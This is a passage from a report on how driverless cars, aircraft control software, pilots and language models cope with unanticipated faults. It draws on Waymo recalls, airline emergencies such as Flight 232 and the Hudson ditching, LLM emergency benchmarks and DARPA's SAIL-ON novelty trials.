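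A human driver would very likely have understood that the woman was still under the car. The software had no lasting record of her after the impact, so a monitor that used the same record would not have stopped the car from moving off. Neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe. If Cruise's designers had made every car stay put after any impact, they would have prevented this injury, but they would also have left cars standing in fast traffic or in front of fire engines.

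### Fixes and what came after them

Several recalls show what happens after a company repairs such a problem. In the United States, a recall of driverless cars is usually a software update that the company reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes why some Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no known trouble with school buses until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, calculated that they were in its way, and drove past it. Waymo received 12 citations related to this behaviour but reported no collisions. Such failures are hard to catch by testing each part of the software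 on its own, because a change to one part can make a previously harmless feature in another part dangerous.

Waymo finished installing a software correction on 17 November 2025 to stop its robotaxis from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after the correction. The problem therefore continued, but the correction may still have reduced it, since the fleet drove for about two months before the correction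 and a year after it.

A driverless car can detect a hazard and still respond badly to it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car needed a different response to the water, and a more sensitive detector would not have helped. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. While it worked on a permanent solution, it restricted where and when they could drive in weather that might flood roads with higher speed limits.

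Freeway construction zones have been the most persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and let the cars return. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Some had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards or had failed to recognise the construction zone. Because the cars shared their software, they could all make the same mistake in one day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do.

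Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more incidents with closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that, according to the state, cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic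 Control* (2026) covers a second recall announced the same day, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected that problem before filing the recall.

None of the freeway incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo's crash record remains much better than that of human drivers. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo told CNN such incidents make up a tiny fraction of its rides. This is a fair answer to whether the cars are safer than people overall, but it is less reassuring about unanticipated situations. The company had recognised construction zones as a problem by April, and two rounds of changes did not solve it.

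A correction also tends to cover only the case that prompted it. The power-cut update deals with dark signals, but in March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reports that during the Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco, several cars stuck in heavy traffic ran out of battery and had to wait for tow trucks. Stopped cars got in the way each time, as they had in December, but for a different reason. Two other measures would help whatever made the cars stop. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments proposed feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software, though Waymo's representative could not commit to this at the hearing. California also passed a law requiring companies, by July 2026, to staff a line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

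The most dependable response in these cases was to withdraw the cars from the roads or weather that caused trouble. A fleet operator can do this within hours and without first understanding the fault, though it reduces service. But withdrawal protects only cars that haven't yet encountered the problem, so a car already among the construction cones still needs a safe action it can take itself.

### Aircraft cannot pull over

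Hobbs and colleagues point out that cars, and aircraft that can land vertically, can stop somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft in flight has to keep moving. Its fallback might be to fly in a circle clear of terrain and other traffic.

The size of such a circle depends on how steeply the aircraft can still bank. In a level turn at speed v and bank angle φ, the radius is v²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 1.8 kilometres. If damage limits the bank to 10 degrees, the radius grows to about 5.8 kilometres. A monitor that still uses the radius for an undamaged aircraft might hand over control in a valley where the damaged aircraft has no room to turn.

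A car with a failing learned controller often still has working brakes to fall back on, but an aircraft with a damaged tail has to use that tail to carry out its fallback. Auto GCAS saved the F-16 because only the pilot had failed, and the controls still worked, so rolling level and pulling up had their normal effect. On NASA's F-15 with its jammed stabilator, pulling the stick produced more roll than pitch, and the same recovery manoeuvre could have made matters worse.

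Fuel also limits how long an aircraft can circle. The fallback can delay the landing, but a pilot or a program eventually has to land the aircraft in whatever condition it is in.

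## Improvisation in emergencies by pilots and by machines

When United Airlines Flight 232 lost the hydraulic power that moved its control surfaces, its crew had to work out in flight how to steer. People often cite the flight as proof that human pilots can do something in an emergency that a program can't. Since then, engineers have written software that can land an airliner on engine thrust alone, and language models have handled simulated emergencies with mixed success. But in nearly all of these cases, people had already thought of the action the machine needed to take.

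### Forty-four minutes on two throttles

The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, each powered by a different engine, and any one system could keep the aircraft under control. On 19 July 1989, about an hour after a DC-10 took off from Denver, a metal disc in its tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the failing engine tore away parts of the third. The NTSB reported that the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had all considered the loss of all three systems too unlikely to need a procedure.

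The aircraft began to descend in a right turn and did not respond to either pilot's controls. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. The crew also started a backup hydraulic pump, without success, and radioed the airline's maintenance centre, which could suggest nothing new.

A DC-10 instructor travelling off duty in first class offered to help and reached the cockpit about 13 minutes after the failure. The captain sent the instructor back to look at the wings through the cabin windows, then handed over the throttles so that the two pilots could keep trying the flight controls. The damaged aircraft kept pulling to the right, so the instructor had to set the two remaining engines to different thrust levels, with one hand on each throttle.

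Unequal thrust swings the nose towards the side with less thrust. On an aircraft with swept wings, that swing also makes the aircraft roll, and the roll turns it. More thrust from both engines together raises the nose, and less lowers it, because the engines hang below the aircraft's centre of gravity.

Pitch was harder to control. An aircraft whose tail surfaces are stuck keeps returning to the speed at which its lift balances its weight. If it flies too slowly, it sinks, picks up too much speed, climbs, slows down and sinks again, in a cycle that lasts about a minute. Pilots normally stop this motion with the elevator and hardly notice it. With thrust alone, they have to add power just as the nose starts to fall and reduce it as soon as the nose starts to rise. Bad timing makes the swings bigger, as in the earlier example of a controller responding to an old reading.

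A thrust change could take 20 to 40 seconds to produce the manoeuvre the crew wanted. In the last 20 seconds, the aircraft sank at an average of 1,620 feet per minute, so a correction that began below about 540 feet could not take full effect before touchdown. At about 100 feet, with less than four seconds left at that rate of descent, the nose pitched down and the right wing dropped.

The right wing tip hit first, and the aircraft rolled over, broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. The NTSB's count of 111 deaths leaves out a passenger who died of injuries 31 days later.

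### What was new about it

Pilots of multi-engine aircraft know that unequal thrust turns an aircraft, because they practise flying with one engine out. In that exercise they cancel the unwanted turn with the rudder. The captain of Flight 232 used the same effect to steer.

Bringing in the instructor solved a different problem, the crew's excessive workload. The captain also gave up on a normal landing when it was no longer possible. Air traffic control had planned for a runway of 8,999 feet, but the aircraft lined up with a closed one of about 6,600 feet. Left turns were difficult, so the captain continued towards it instead of trying to reach the longer one.

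Steering with thrust was not a wholly new idea. The instructor had studied Japan Air Lines Flight 123, a Boeing 747 that lost all its hydraulics in 1985, and had practised similar situations in a simulator. But the captain had levelled the wings with thrust before the instructor arrived, so that step did not depend on the instructor's knowledge. The preparation probably helped more with the long job of damping the swings.

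After the crash, the NTSB had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same failure in a DC-10 simulator. They could control the speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The NTSB concluded that airlines could not usefully train crews for such a landing, and that nobody could have landed the damaged DC-10 successfully on a runway.

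That conclusion does not apply to every aircraft. In November 2003 a missile hit an Airbus A300 cargo aircraft leaving Baghdad and knocked out all its hydraulics. The three crew members landed it on a runway using engine thrust alone to control it. The aircraft then ran off the side of the runway, but all three survived.

The DC-10's manufacturer also made a repeat less likely by adding a valve that closes when the third hydraulic system starts to lose fluid. With the same damage, a crew would keep the inboard ailerons and could adjust the angle of the tailplane at half the usual rate, which would give them direct control over speed. Aviation usually responds to an unanticipated fault with this kind of fix, so the next crew has less to improvise.

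### Software that lands on thrust alone

In the early 1990s, NASA engineers wrote software to do what Flight 232's crew had done by hand. The pilot selected a direction and an angle of climb or descent, and the software moved the throttles to achieve them. Pilots used it to land an F-15 in 1993 and an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, in 1995.

The engines respond no faster to a computer than to a pilot, but a computer can measure the flight path many times a second and start adding thrust when the descent has barely begun to steepen, before a pilot would notice. It can therefore keep the swings small. The landings show that software can carry out the manoeuvre well, but they don't show that it could have saved Flight 232, because the test aircraft were undamaged.

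NASA later tested a successor that used neural networks in piloted simulations. It uses the normal control surfaces while they work. After a failure, it can use the remaining surfaces in unusual ways, and the engines when those are not enough. The neural networks then correct for the difference between the expected and actual response. The system does not need an exact diagnosis of the failure. NASA's F-15 tests with a jammed stabilator came from the same line of research.

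Software like this could start steering with the engines, the first creative step Flight 232's crew took, faster than any pilot, but only because its designers knew about Flight 232 and had included the engines among its controls. Dally and van Kampen's attitude controller, by contrast, sends commands only to the elevator, ailerons and rudder, so no amount of training could teach it to steer with the engines. If engineers gave it the throttles and trained it without hydraulics, it might well discover thrust steering by trial and error, much as damaged robots discover new gaits. But somebody would first have to think of switching off all three hydraulic systems in the simulator, and the simulator would have to model the effects of unequal thrust. Flight 232's crew also got help from an instructor who was sitting in first class, which a program could not have done by searching over throttle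 settings.

### Pilots under surprise

Comparing a typical program with an exceptional crew would be unfair. Most pilots never face a failure like Flight 232's, and experiments suggest that even familiar emergencies become much harder when they arise in an unfamiliar way.

According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether pilots can apply the emergency skills they learn in training. In their experiment, published in 2013, 18 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator and faced events they had all practised, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when an event came up the way it does in training, but less appropriately and with great variation when the same event came as a surprise.

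Airline checks tend to use the same few scenarios, so pilots can learn the scenario instead of the skill. The gap between how pilots handle practiced and unexpected emergencies looks a lot like the gap between trained and new faults in learned controllers. More varied and less predictable simulator sessions seem to help pilots in unexpected situations, just as varied training helps a drone on an unfamiliar track.

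Pilots can respond disastrously to a surprise, as the crash of Air France Flight 447 shows. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute, and holding a steady attitude and thrust until then would have kept the aircraft safe. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

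Pilots already had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, so this was an anticipated fault. The crew never recognised the stall, and the automation made it harder to recognise. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept as valid, and lowering the nose, which was the correct action, set it off again.

### The Hudson landing

The ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in January 2009 is the best-known recent success. Geese struck both engines of the Airbus A320 shortly after take-off from LaGuardia. The aircraft never climbed above about 3,060 feet and was in the water three and a half minutes after the bird strike. Everyone survived, and investigators later tested how much better another crew could have done.

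The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their time. The NTSB found that the pilots ran out of time during the first of its three parts and never reached the guidance on ditching. The recommended speed for restarting the engines was 300 knots, but the plane was too low and slow to reach it. The captain immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator engine, although this was the eleventh step on the list and the crew only got as far as the ninth. He also chose a different flap setting from the one in the checklist, judging that it would leave more energy to slow the descent just above the water.

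Ditching already had its own procedures, so the crew did not invent it. They adapted a procedure to a situation its writers had not considered, and they chose the river quickly. The captain called a return to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice", because an aircraft that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to land.

The NTSB then had pilots try to reach an airport in a simulator. They knew exactly what was coming and turned back as soon as the engines failed:

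| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

Overall, the pilots landed in 8 of 15 attempts. Only one run included a 35-second delay before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and decide what to do, and that landing failed. One run is weak evidence, but a delay should make landing harder because a glider keeps losing height.

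A program that recognised the failure and turned at once might therefore have reached a runway, but the attempt would have been risky, since nearly half of the fully briefed pilots' attempts failed. The program would have needed an accurate estimate of how far the damaged aircraft could glide, and a rule for choosing the river if that estimate was doubtful.

Regulators had approved the aircraft for ditching on the assumption that it would meet the water at an angle of about half a degree, which the simulations also tested. In 11 of 12 usable runs, pilots aiming for that angle came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. The real landing was at 3.4 degrees, so the Hudson captain did about as well as pilots who had been told what to expect. The exception was an Airbus test pilot, who levelled off just above the water at high speed and let the aircraft slow until it settled.

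### The rescues people remember

Flight 232 and the Hudson landing are famous because so many people survived. They are poor evidence of how often pilots improvise successfully, because people are less likely to remember unsuccessful attempts. Suppose 100 crews face a failure that no procedure covers, and 10 find a way out. If the public remembers 8 of those 10 successes and only 9 of the 90 unsuccessful attempts, crews will appear to succeed in 8 of 17 cases, or 47% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

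Accident files miss many successful improvisations, because a crew that deals with a strange fault and lands normally may leave only a maintenance entry. They can also miss failures to improvise, because when a crew dies without trying something that would have worked, nobody may ever discover that the option existed.

No one knows how often human pilots succeed against unanticipated faults. The simulator results are more useful than the famous cases because they include the failures. They suggest that evaluators should compare a machine with a sample of ordinary crews given the same faults without warning, rather than with the crew of Flight 232.

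### What would count as machine invention

For a machine in an emergency, invention can mean finding a workable action that its designers did not list, for a reason the machine can use again. By this definition, a program invents if it levels the wings because it predicts from the engines' positions that unequal thrust will roll the aircraft, but not if it moves every control at random and happens to level them. A tester could distinguish the two programs by changing the damage so that the aircraft rolls the other way, or by using an aircraft with four engines, and checking whether the program still finds a workable action.

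The definition depends on what one counts as an option. Flight 232's crew could move the throttles to any setting, but nobody had listed using them as a substitute for the flight controls. New uses like this matter here because almost any action is some combination of movements that a machine can already make.

AI systems can invent things in other fields. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one set of polynomials can be reversed by another. The counterexample shows the claim is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

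*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests improvisation with everyday objects, which are closer to what a pilot has to work with. It gave ten language models about 14,000 tasks that require using an object in an unusual way, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. The model reads a description of the available objects, their parts and their properties, and must name the right object and part. GPT-5.2 chose the right object in 52% of tasks, but chose both the right object and the right part in only 18%. The highest score for both was 26%, by Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model.

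The models did worse on rarer uses, which matter most for unanticipated faults, and in scenes with more objects. Asking them to reason through the parts and properties step by step changed little. When the models had to explore the scene interactively instead of reading a full description, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14% to 8% on the tasks used for that comparison.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. Each task has one preset answer, so a different answer that works counts as wrong, although the researchers used a language model to screen out tasks with better alternatives. When GPT-5.2 picked the right object and part, another model rated the feasibility of its plan at 4.4 out of 5. The models tested are also older than today's best. Still, the results suggest that a model can often recognize that an object might be useful without identifying what makes it useful, and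 an emergency plan needs both.

### Language models in simulated emergencies

Flight emergencies with a known answer are an easier test, because the model only has to carry out the right procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergencies in two simulated light aircraft, including engine fires, electrical failures and stuck landing gear. The model read instruments and set switches while an imaginary human pilot steered. It could not look up the emergency procedures, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

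The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, completed 72.6% of its attempts without breaking a safety rule, and the worst completed 12.3%. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 53% of the tasks. In two-thirds of failed attempts, the model achieved the critical goals, such as putting out the fire, but skipped other required steps. Models often skipped steps they had completed in another attempt at the same task.

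Some of the other errors came from sensible general knowledge. After an electrical fire, one model left the standby battery off because it had switched it off to fight the fire, but that aircraft's handbook requires the pilot to turn it back on. Yuan and colleagues selected 20 emergency tasks in which several models had made the same plausible mistake. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its attempts on those tasks and 80% on a comparison set. This is a problem for improvisation because a model facing an unanticipated fault has little besides general knowledge to rely on, and it has to identify when that knowledge applies to the particular machine.

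A test on a simulated underwater vehicle came closer to presenting an unanticipated fault. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) moved the vehicle's centre of gravity forward, as happened on a real vehicle when its battery slid. No sensor measures this shift. Ordinary software steered the vehicle until it detected that something was wrong, then passed the sensor records to a language model without naming the fault. The model had to rank possible causes and decide whether to continue the mission or abort it by dropping a weight and floating up.

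GPT-5.5 included the true cause among its top three in 85% to 90% of trials, depending on how much engineering guidance it received. The best of three smaller models, which could run on a single graphics card, did so in 60% to 78%. Weaker models often named the elevator as the cause, although the records showed it moving exactly as commanded.

Deciding what to do was a separate skill. A shift of 5 millimetres was manageable, so the vehicle should continue. A shift of 5 centimetres was more than the elevator could correct, so it should abort. The table shows how often each model chose correctly:

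| Model | Small shift, level cruise | Small shift, descent | Large shift, level cruise | Large shift, descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
| nemotron | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| gemma4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma4 aborted every time, so it never made the wrong choice on the dangerous fault. GPT-5.5 was better at telling the dangerous fault from harmless ones, but it continued in two-thirds of the trials in which the large shift occurred during a descent. The vehicle was supposed to point down and get deeper during a descent, so the fault partly looked like normal behaviour. A rule of always aborting would have protected the vehicle better in those trials, but it would also have abandoned every mission with a harmless fault.

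The smaller models took a median of 45 to 250 seconds to answer. A vehicle pointing 30 degrees down at 1.45 metres per second would sink about 180 metres in 250 seconds if nothing slowed it. Flight 1549 lasted only about 212 seconds after the bird strike. Larger models in a data centre may answer sooner, but a vehicle under ice can't communicate with a data centre.

Neither test required invention as defined above. Yuan and colleagues tested known procedures, and Halba and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise an unlisted cause and choose between two listed responses. These skills would still be useful in many emergencies, including that of Flight 447, whose crew needed a correct diagnosis far more than a new idea.

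### Acting without a reliable check

The Jacobian counterexample was easy to trust because anyone could check it. A wrong answer would have wasted some computing time, and the model could have tried again. In an emergency, a wrong action may destroy the machine, and the information needed to detect the mistake may be missing or arrive too late.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial answer for factories and chemical plants. When the plant's ordinary logic does not cover a fault, a language model suggests a response, and a separate program tests it against fixed rules or in a simulation before the plant carries it out.

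In *OperAItor*, two of the same researchers, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), compared several ways of checking language models' suggestions. They simulated an acetone plant in 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as failed pumps and loss of cooling. With no help, the plant shut down in 18 of them. Three small language models whose suggestions were checked reduced this to between 5 and 8.

The quality of the check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. The plant shut down in 13 scenarios when nothing checked that model's suggestions, in 7 when fixed rules screened them, and in 15 when a language model judged them. An unreliable checker can therefore be worse than none, because it may reject good actions as well as approve bad ones.

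In four scenarios with loss of cooling to the condenser, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant running. The best result, 5 shutdowns, was therefore close to the lowest possible with single actions. A sequence of actions might have prevented some of these four shutdowns. An action outside the permitted list might have too, such as using a source of cooling that nobody had included, and finding one would be invention in the sense used here.

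The simulated check also used a model that matched the simulated plant exactly, and an unanticipated fault would break that match. If every suggestion failed, an independent safety system could still shut the plant down, an option an aircraft doesn't have in flight.

Even a fairly good checker leaves a lot of risk when few of the proposed actions would work. Suppose a model proposes 20 actions, of which one would work, and the checker approves 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. On average it approves 0.9 good actions and 1.9 bad ones, so only about a third of the approved actions would work. In mathematics the bad ones would fail the next check, but in an emergency a pilot or a program may have to pick one with no chance to undo it.

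Some emergency actions are easier to test than others. Flight 232's captain could reduce thrust on one engine, see within seconds whether the wings levelled, and put the lever back if they did not. The crew had height to spare and 44 minutes to learn how the aircraft responded. A program could also run small, reversible tests, like the probe in the earlier example. The Hudson captain could not test the choice between the river and the runway this way, because turning back would have used up the height needed to reach the water safely.

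## The tests and examples that would answer a sceptic

A sceptic can easily object to most of the recoveries described so far. The builders usually chose the fault, or they showed one good run, or a much simpler controller might have done as well. The organisers of a trial could rule out these objections by planning for them. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme has come closest to doing this. Its independent testers secretly changed the rules of games and simulations, and even a leading program lost most of its advantage on some of the changes.

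### What a convincing trial needs

Outsiders should choose the faults and keep them secret, because builders who know a fault can prepare for it without meaning to. In its 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, DARPA objected to studies in which researchers invented the novelties their own programs would face. The Decoder reports an extreme case in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known computer game with the help of hand-crafted software, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

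The builders should also hand over the controller before the examiners reveal any faults. Otherwise they could repair it between trials, and the final score would partly reflect what they had learned from earlier faults. A controller that learns in service can still be tested if the examiners set its learning rule and starting weights in advance, let it learn during each trial, and reset it before the next. Pinto, Renz and colleagues proposed such resets in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* so that every trial tests the same program.

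The organisers should count every attempt, because a controller that recovers from only half its faults will still produce about 50 impressive videos in 100 attempts. They also need to define recovery before they start, because the result can depend on the definition. In SAIL-ON's military scenario, Chadwick and colleagues gave a program half marks for detecting the novelty and aborting the mission. That is sensible for an air strike, but not for an airliner with damaged controls, which still has to land.

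The examiners have to show that each fault is survivable, because a failure that no controller could have prevented can't be used to judge the one being tested. A skilled pilot who knows the fault could retry it in a simulator until a landing succeeds, or a program with full information could search for a solution. Both methods are biased, because the examiners would drop every fault for which they found no solution, including any that a more inventive controller might have solved.

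A learned controller might also score well only because the faults were easy, so ordinary human crews and conventional controllers should face the same faults, also without warning. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which programs fought simulated wildfires under conditions that differed from training. After 256 runs per program, the two best entries were not significantly better than a rule that always fought the smallest fire.

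Luck can also distort human scores. The ARC Prize foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar games, originally used the second-best human player as its baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, with that baseline, a single unlucky choice could dominate a player's score in at least one level. Using a sample of ordinary crews would reduce this effect.

Finally, the examiners should repeat a random sample of the trials on real hardware. NASA's engineers had tuned the F-15's first network in simulation for a jammed stabilator, yet the network contributed to oscillations in flight. If a real drone responded to ten randomly chosen faults as the simulator had predicted, the simulator could still be wrong about as many as 26% of all the simulated faults, at 95% confidence. Agreement on 29 faults would lower that limit to just below 10%.

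### A means of control that was not in training

A controller that can repeat a recovery it has practised is useful, but repeating it doesn't show that the controller can cope with something unanticipated. The examiners should therefore check whether the action that worked was in its training. If the controller learned in a simulator, they can search the training records for the same action in a similar emergency. They can also train a second copy without those episodes and see whether it still recovers.

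Neither check is practical for a large language model, which may well have learned from accident reports. The examiners could instead change the machine so that an action learned from those reports no longer works, for example by moving the engines.

Only a level 4 fault can show whether a controller can find a substitute for its usual controls. At lower levels, the usual controls still have some effect, and pushing them harder or for longer is often enough. Flight 232 would be a good test of a controller that can move the throttles but has never practised without hydraulics. But the accident is too famous to keep secret, so the examiners would need a less familiar equivalent.

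Even a level 4 fault does not guarantee a test of invention, since NASA's thrust-steering software might pass easily.

### The Monopoly trials

SAIL-ON ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) recounts that DARPA chose ten teams to build programs and six to test them. By the end, each program had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains, plus a military simulation.

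One domain was the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the simulator and a library of about 45 to 50 novelties for the evaluations. Kejriwal and Thomas published examples but kept the evaluation software secret. In one example, the players roll between three and five dice instead of two. In another, the property Boardwalk gets a colour of its own, so its owner can build hotels there without first buying the neighbouring property. Programs had to adapt as they played and could not go offline to retrain.

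*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the trials from the perspective of the team that built the program. In each trial, the program played 100 games against three simple programs. At some point the evaluators introduced one novelty and kept it for the remaining games. The program also had to report when the game had changed. A trial counted as a correct detection only if the program raised no false alarm before the change.

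Their program won 76% of its games without novelty. The evaluators sorted the novelties by kind and difficulty:

| Kind of novelty | Games won (easy / medium / hard) | Trials with correct detection (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | 71% / 65% / 29% | 40% / 47% / 48% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 70% / 94% / 62% | 90% / 90% / 75% |
| Changed layout, such as the order of properties | 75% / 78% / 82% | 52% / 32% / 32% |

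Four equally good players would each win 25% of the games, so the program lost nearly all its advantage on hard novelties of the first kind. The best rival program won 43% of those games. In three of the nine categories, the program won more often than it had without novelty, presumably because those changes suited its strategy or hurt its opponents more. The difficulty labels also predicted its results poorly, since it did best on the "hard" layout changes. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

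The program often won without detecting that anything had changed. With hard layout changes, it detected the novelty in 32% of trials but won 82% of its games. Across the research programme, Holder and colleagues found that good performance after a change did not directly depend on accurate detection. This is encouraging for controllers robust enough to carry on, but it doesn't help a design that relies on a monitor to trigger a fallback.

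The results are good evidence that a program can cope with changes its builders did not know about. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers, because this program was a hand-written planner. It looked one move ahead and estimated the value of the result from rents, dice probabilities and other quantities it could update. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had rejected a large pre-trained neural network because they did not know how the game would change.

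The program could also lose several games while it adapted, whereas an aircraft may have to survive a new failure the first time it happens. SAIL-ON did separately measure performance in the first 10% of games after a change, which is closer to what matters in an emergency.

The secrecy had limits. DARPA planned for only one team to create novelties in each domain, so one group devised all the novelties the Monopoly programs faced. Kejriwal and Thomas periodically released some used novelties to help builders improve before the next evaluation. They also trusted the builders not to exploit accidental clues in the software. Holder and colleagues point out that hiding the novelties makes it hard for outside reviewers to verify the results.

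*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) covers the simpler case of programs that cannot adapt. Researchers changed the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the permitted actions in poker, and the programs' robustness varied widely with the kind of change. A fixed controller's score on one kind of novelty therefore poorly predicts its score on another.

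### People and programs under inverted gravity

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, gave people and programs the same novelties in a version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. They applied eight novelties to five kinds of physical task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target. They designed every task so that a solution existed, but only for a player who dealt with the novelty. The 47 people were not experienced players. The table shows six of the eight novelties:

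| Novelty | Tasks people passed | Tasks the best program passed |
|---|---|---|
| An object has a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 29% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% |
| Gravity is inverted | 92% | 3% |

The programs had an easier test in some ways. People had four tasks with the novelty in each trial and were scored on the last two, while the programs had 40 and were scored on the last 20. Gamage and colleagues also told the learning programs when the novelty began. The program that scored 3% under inverted gravity fired at random, and none of the others scored above 1%.

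Part of the explanation is that the adaptive programs aimed with a trajectory planner that the researchers had supplied, which assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the usual side. The programs could not adjust the planner, so learning could not help them much. Similarly, the business jet's controller could not learn to steer with throttles it did not have. A fair comparison between people and machines has to give both the same options. These programs are also several years old.

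### Novelty in a simulated air strike

*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues) tests a planner that sends aircraft to destroy a radar station defended by missiles. Each campaign had 20 battles, and a novelty appeared in one of them and remained for the rest. After each battle, the planner compared the outcome with its prediction and, if the two differed too much, searched for a change to its model that would explain the difference.

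In the more realistic of two simulators, a planner that could not adapt never destroyed the target after a novelty. An otherwise identical planner that could adapt destroyed it in 64% of battles when the target had become harder to destroy, 71% in severe weather, and only 9% when the enemy missiles had gained range. In that last case, 64% of its aircraft survived, while none of the other planner's did. Before any novelty, however, the planner that could not adapt always destroyed the target, while the adaptive one did so in 78% to 100% of battles.

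A sceptic would have two good objections. First, the planner could revise its model only after a battle, so it could lose an aircraft to the longer-range missiles before it learned to avoid them. Second, Chao and colleagues chose by hand which parts of the model the planner could change, and these parts, including bad-weather zones, missile range and the target's toughness, closely match the novelties in the test. Chao had also co-written the earlier paper by Chadwick and colleagues that described such novelties, so the builders and testers were less independent of each other than in Monopoly.

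The planner sometimes made the right move for the wrong reason. When advanced enemy jets appeared, it often attributed its losses to longer-range missiles and kept further away, which also happened to avoid the jets. An examiner who recorded only the outcome would count this as a recovery, but the same response might fail if the jets came from another direction.

### Language models on altered computers

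A partial successor to SAIL-ON tests language models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model could already do and, without telling it, changed something the solution depended on, for example by making a folder read-only. They kept an altered task only if the original solution failed and a revised one worked, so each task met the survivability requirement and could not be solved by repeating the original solution.

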